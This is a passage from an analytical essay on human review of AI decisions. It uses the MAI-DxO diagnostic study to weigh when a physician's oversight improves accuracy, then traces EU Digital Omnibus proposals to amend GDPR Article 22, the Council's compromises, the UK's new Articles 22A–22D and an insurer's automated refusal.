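The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but she nearly halves the errors of the worst system and more than doubles those of the best. In general, her review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *w* the share of correct results she overrules. If the system errs once in 100 cases, she would have to overrule fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct results for this to hold.

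A study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to simulate a panel of physicians who challenge each other's ideas. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the experiment. The system or a physician receives a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a final diagnosis. Another language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals information only on request.

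According to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians were right on 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases that led to a hospital admission, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

Suppose one of these physicians had to approve the system's diagnoses for 1,000 of the difficult cases, and her mistakes were independent of the system's. She would be right and the system wrong in about 61 cases, while the system would be right and she wrong in about 532. If she insisted on her own diagnosis whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to her own 36%. To match the system's accuracy, she would have to be almost nine times as likely to override it when only she was right as when only it was right. Cases that are hard for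 the system are probably also hard for her, which would leave her fewer than 61 chances to improve on it.

This is a calculation, because the study did not test physicians as overseers. It also measured a narrow skill. The exchanges were written, and when a file did not answer a question, the Gatekeeper could generate an answer that nobody had observed in the patient, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the answers used for scoring may have been wrong. Specialists would presumably do better than generalists on cases in their own field. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. These limits do not eliminate the gap of 47 percentage points, and a hospital should not assume that a generalist who disagrees with such a system is correcting an error.

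Research on other tasks supports this. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost accuracy where the AI was better than the person and gained where the person was better. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this goes too far, because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone, which is often the realistic alternative. The knee study is an exception to the pattern, since its AI was more accurate than the average clinician and the two together were more accurate still.

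Withholding the AI's doubtful answers helps only in some cases. In a simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that suppressing some of the AI's predictions improved joint performance when the human was better than the AI, but showing all of them worked better when the AI was better than the human.

### What remains for a person to do

When an AI system is clearly better at a task than the human reviewer, the reviewer's role needs a justification other than redoing the task.

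One reason to override the system is that the person may know something it does not. MAI-DxO can only reason about the information it receives. A nurse can notice that the blood sample came from another patient, or that a man who says he has no pain cannot stand upright. Such an override corrects the input, and it can be right even if the nurse would have done badly on all 304 cases from the journal. A hospital could therefore ask staff to check facts they can observe and let the system weigh them.

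A person can also watch for failures of the system as a whole. An update may make it worse, or it may be used on patients with a disease that was rare when its developers tested it. A specialist who compares its diagnoses with later findings can notice such failures even if they can't diagnose any particular case better than the system does.

Some decisions have no correct answer, so a system cannot be more accurate than a person at making them. A cancer diagnosis does not determine whether an 85-year-old patient should have surgery, because that depends on what she wants from the time she has left. Nor is there a correct amount of risk for a bank to accept for the sake of first-time borrowers. A person can also listen to someone who objects and take responsibility for the answer. The person does not need to be more accurate than the system to do this, but does need the power to change the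 result when the objection raises something new.

These reasons justify less access to private data than a full second opinion would. If a physician rereads a patient's entire psychiatric history to second-guess a system that is right far more often than she is, the patient loses privacy and may get a worse diagnosis. That reading would be hard to call necessary under the GDPR. A check of identity, current symptoms and the patient's wishes needs only part of the file.

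Disagreement between the physician and the system can still be useful if neither automatically overrules the other. A hospital could respond by ordering another test or asking a specialist, and let the new evidence decide. In the example of 1,000 difficult cases, the two would disagree in at least 593, too many to follow up every time. The hospital would have to reserve follow-up for cases where the physician can name a fact the system has not taken into account, or where acting on a wrong diagnosis would do serious harm.

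## Proposals to change the rules on automated decisions

Article 22 GDPR is a rule against letting software make decisions alone. If software judges some cases better than the person who checks it, the rule needs a reason other than accuracy. The European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, mainly to give companies more legal certainty, and negotiations continue. The UK has already replaced the article in its own version of the GDPR.

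### The Commission's proposal

The Commission presented two packages on 19 November 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus*. One became the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The other, the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and several other laws.

Article 22 is now written as a right with three exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's alternative, under which a serious decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the same three situations. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that this moves away from the general ban.

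The new wording alone changes less than it may seem to, because a ban with three exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission limited to three situations. It could still affect doubtful cases, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to do so if the law no longer described a right.

The more important change is to the contract exception, which covers decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if a company has an effective and less intrusive alternative. A bank that could pay someone to assess a €500 loan would therefore struggle to rely on the exception, although the authorities accept that very large numbers of applications can make human involvement impractical. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter whether a person could make the decision. The exception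 would still apply only if the bank needed a decision on creditworthiness before lending, and recital 38 would require the bank to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

Business groups welcomed this, and they have a point. An employee can nearly always make a decision if the company accepts the cost and delay, so the exception hardly ever applies on a strict reading. But if the strict reading were dropped, almost any company could automate decisions about prospective customers, who would have to rely on their right to a human review afterwards.

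The Commission did not propose to change the paragraphs on safeguards and special-category data, so companies still could not use the contract exception for decisions based on health data.

### What happened to it in the Council

The Council's first compromise, of 20 February 2026, dropped the proposed change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls the article a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions and welcomes the decision to drop the change.

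Part of the change soon returned in a second compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, describes how this text keeps the prohibition and the right but clarifies the contract exception in recital 38. Under that recital, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could also make it. The third compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restores the words "shall have the right not to be subject to a decision". Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the recital now mentions this right as well.

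Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. If the final text keeps this arrangement, a bank could cite the recital in its favour, but the Court of Justice could still read "necessary" strictly. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticises the Council's use of this method in general, arguing that it shortens the articles, lengthens the recitals and leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings created the need for reform. This is a fair description of Article 22, though the regulators' reading of "necessary" also has a basis in the word's ordinary meaning.

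The Council presidency defended its caution in a note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Many governments had complained that the Commission had supplied no impact assessment, and the presidency did not want simplification to alter the GDPR's core principles. The note lists 17 ways the presidency's text would simplify the law, none of which concerns automated decisions. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Council took the package off its agenda later that month because eight countries led by Germany wanted more time.

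The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* both summarise its changes to the GDPR, and neither mentions Article 22. The spring compromise, which puts the right in the article and the contract clarification in the recital, has therefore probably survived. This is an inference, and the Council changed its position on the legal basis for AI between June and October.

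Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) ("More AI training, less data protection"). Parliament was expected to adopt its own position in February 2027. A Council of the EU paper notes that in March 2026 the heads of government called for agreement on simplification before the end of 2026. On Parliament's timetable, talks on the GDPR cannot begin by then. The Paypers, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have favoured looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals.

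### Finding out how a decision came about

Another amendment affects people who want to challenge a decision. The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam used their right of access to find out how software had treated them. The Commission would have let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could have argued that a driver who wanted evidence for a lawsuit was abusing the right in this way.

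The Council of the EU's May text instead requires the company to show abusive intent, and Lewis Silkin describes the October position in similar terms. One of the recital's examples is a request made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". This wording is loose enough that a company could try to argue that it covers collecting evidence for a court, though that is not the same as obstructing the court. The draft also exempts some small businesses from the duty to tell customers how their data is used, unless the business takes solely automated decisions.

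### Sensitive data in AI development

A company that trains a model on customers' letters will collect some mentions of illness, even if it doesn't want them. Article 9 of the GDPR still applies, so the company needs an exception. The Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI, and the Council has narrowed it.

| | Commission's proposal | Council's May text |
|---|---|---|
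| Data covered | Special-category data in AI development and operation | Only data involved incidentally and residually |
| When the company finds such data | Remove them | Erase them |
| If this takes too much effort | Keep them out of the system's output and away from others | Also protect them from any further processing |
| Later checks | None specified | Regular tests of the safeguards, with records |
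| What users type into a finished system | Not mentioned | Excluded, according to the recital |

Both versions require the company to first try to avoid collecting the data. The October position adds safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

Under the May wording, a chatbot company could not use the exception to let staff read messages about depression, because users typed them into a finished system. The exception could cover a customer's illness that turns up in old training data, but the company would still have to search the data to find what it must erase. If employees do the search, they read the private details that the rule is meant to protect, so it makes sense to search with software first and have people check only a sample.

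The exception would not permit automated decisions based on health data either, because the May text does not add it to the two grounds on which Article 22 allows such decisions.

Latvia objected that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). A company that accidentally collected data on religious beliefs in an AI training set could use the exception, but a hospital that did so in an ordinary database could not. The EDPB and the EDPS gave a joint opinion on the package in February, and the Council's April note describes the narrowed exception as consistent with that opinion.

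The same objection applies to a separate article that would name legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. The Council's presidency deleted the article in April, partly because data protection authorities had already accepted that basis, and kept only a recital. In September, IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) argued that a recital would not give companies enough certainty and that countries could interpret it differently. The October position includes the article again, as Article 88bis.

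Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* reports Max Schrems of noyb as saying that the new article would make something that is illegal in a spreadsheet legal with an AI agent. noyb reads the law as presuming that a company's interest in AI outweighs the individual's. Rudl describes a smaller change, since companies would still rely on Article 6 and people could still object. On either reading, the article provides no exception under Article 9, so a company would still need one for its staff to read users' health data.

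### The UK's new test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A company no longer needs one of three exceptions before it lets software take a serious decision. It still needs an ordinary legal basis, which cannot be the new one for "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime. It must also tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

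Stricter conditions remain for decisions based even partly on special-category data. Without the person's explicit consent to the processing, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and the processing must be necessary for a substantial public interest.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute a test that EU courts and authorities have had to infer from the word "solely". The Act does not specify what the person must do, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision results from profiling. A lender's decisions could therefore count as solely automated if its staff almost always follow a credit score, much as in the SCHUFA case, although that judgment does not bind UK courts. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as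 meaningful, and could use them to accept or exclude a routine click on "approve".

In its guidance on the old Article 22, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treated token human involvement as insufficient. It asked whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to change it. The ICO committed to revising this guidance for the new articles. Its view of what a reviewer must do matters more than before, because the definition of human involvement determines whether a company has to offer the safeguards at all.

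### An insurer's refusal under three sets of rules

Suppose a gardener applies online for life insurance. Software refuses her because her income is too low for the cover she wants, and no employee sees the application. In a second case, the software refuses her because she has disclosed a heart condition. Assume that either refusal affects her significantly.

| Reason for the refusal | EU law now | Commission's proposal | UK law |
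|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Prohibited unless automation is necessary for the contract, a law authorises it or she explicitly consents | Allowed for the contract, even if an employee could decide | Allowed with safeguards |
| Heart condition | Prohibited without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Same as now | Prohibited without explicit consent, or a contract or legal basis together with a substantial public interest |

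The insurer's position on the refusal based on income is weakest under current EU law, because it would have to explain why an employee could not spend a few minutes comparing the applicant's income with the cover she wants. Under the Commission's proposal it would not have to make that argument, and under UK law it would not need an exception at all. In all three cases the applicant could ask for a person to look at her application. If the Council's recital becomes law and the courts follow it, the insurer's position would be close to its position under the Commission's proposal.

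For the heart condition, EU and UK law differ more than their similar wording suggests. UK data-protection law already treats underwriting insurance as a purpose that can serve a substantial public interest, so an insurer there may be able to refuse her automatically without her consent if it can show that the decision is necessary for the contract. In the EU, the insurer would need a specific law to do this, and national laws vary. Germany's data protection act, for instance, lets insurers approve claims automatically using health data, but does not cover refusing an applicant. Without such a law, the insurer would have to rely on explicit consent, which applicants may not give freely.

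Under the looser rules, employees review a decision after it is made instead of before, and only if the person affected asks. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 300 people a year, and employees correct 60% of the mistakes they review. If they reviewed every refusal, they would correct 180 mistakes. If only one in five of those wrongly refused asks for a review, employees would correct 36. Better information about the right to a review would narrow the gap, but some people will always assume that the refusal was right.

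Reviewing every refusal also reduces privacy. In the second version, employees would read the medical answers of every refused applicant, including those who would rather apply elsewhere. If reviews happened only on request, they would read only the answers of people who asked for one. This is a reasonable argument for automating refusals based on simple facts such as income, where a mistake is easy to recognise and applying again is easy. It is weaker for health, because an applicant may not know that the insurer misread her condition, and some insurers ask whether another company has refused her.

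### The joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. From December 2027 the insurer will therefore have to assign an overseer to its software, whether or not the GDPR changes. The Commission and the EDPB have not yet published their joint guidelines, so the insurer has no official text on how the two laws fit together.

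For automated decisions, the guidelines would help most by settling whether appointing an overseer affects Article 22 of the GDPR. On the wording of the two laws, it does not unless the overseer also takes part in the individual decision. The guidelines could also specify how much of the gardener's file the overseer may open, and whether the gardener's explanation should come under the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act.

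The guidelines' advice on contracts may soon be out of date, because Parliament and the Council could still change the contract exception in 2027. The advice on what a reviewer must do should last longer, because neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's May text changes the word "solely". A company in the EU would still have to show that its employee could and did influence the decision.
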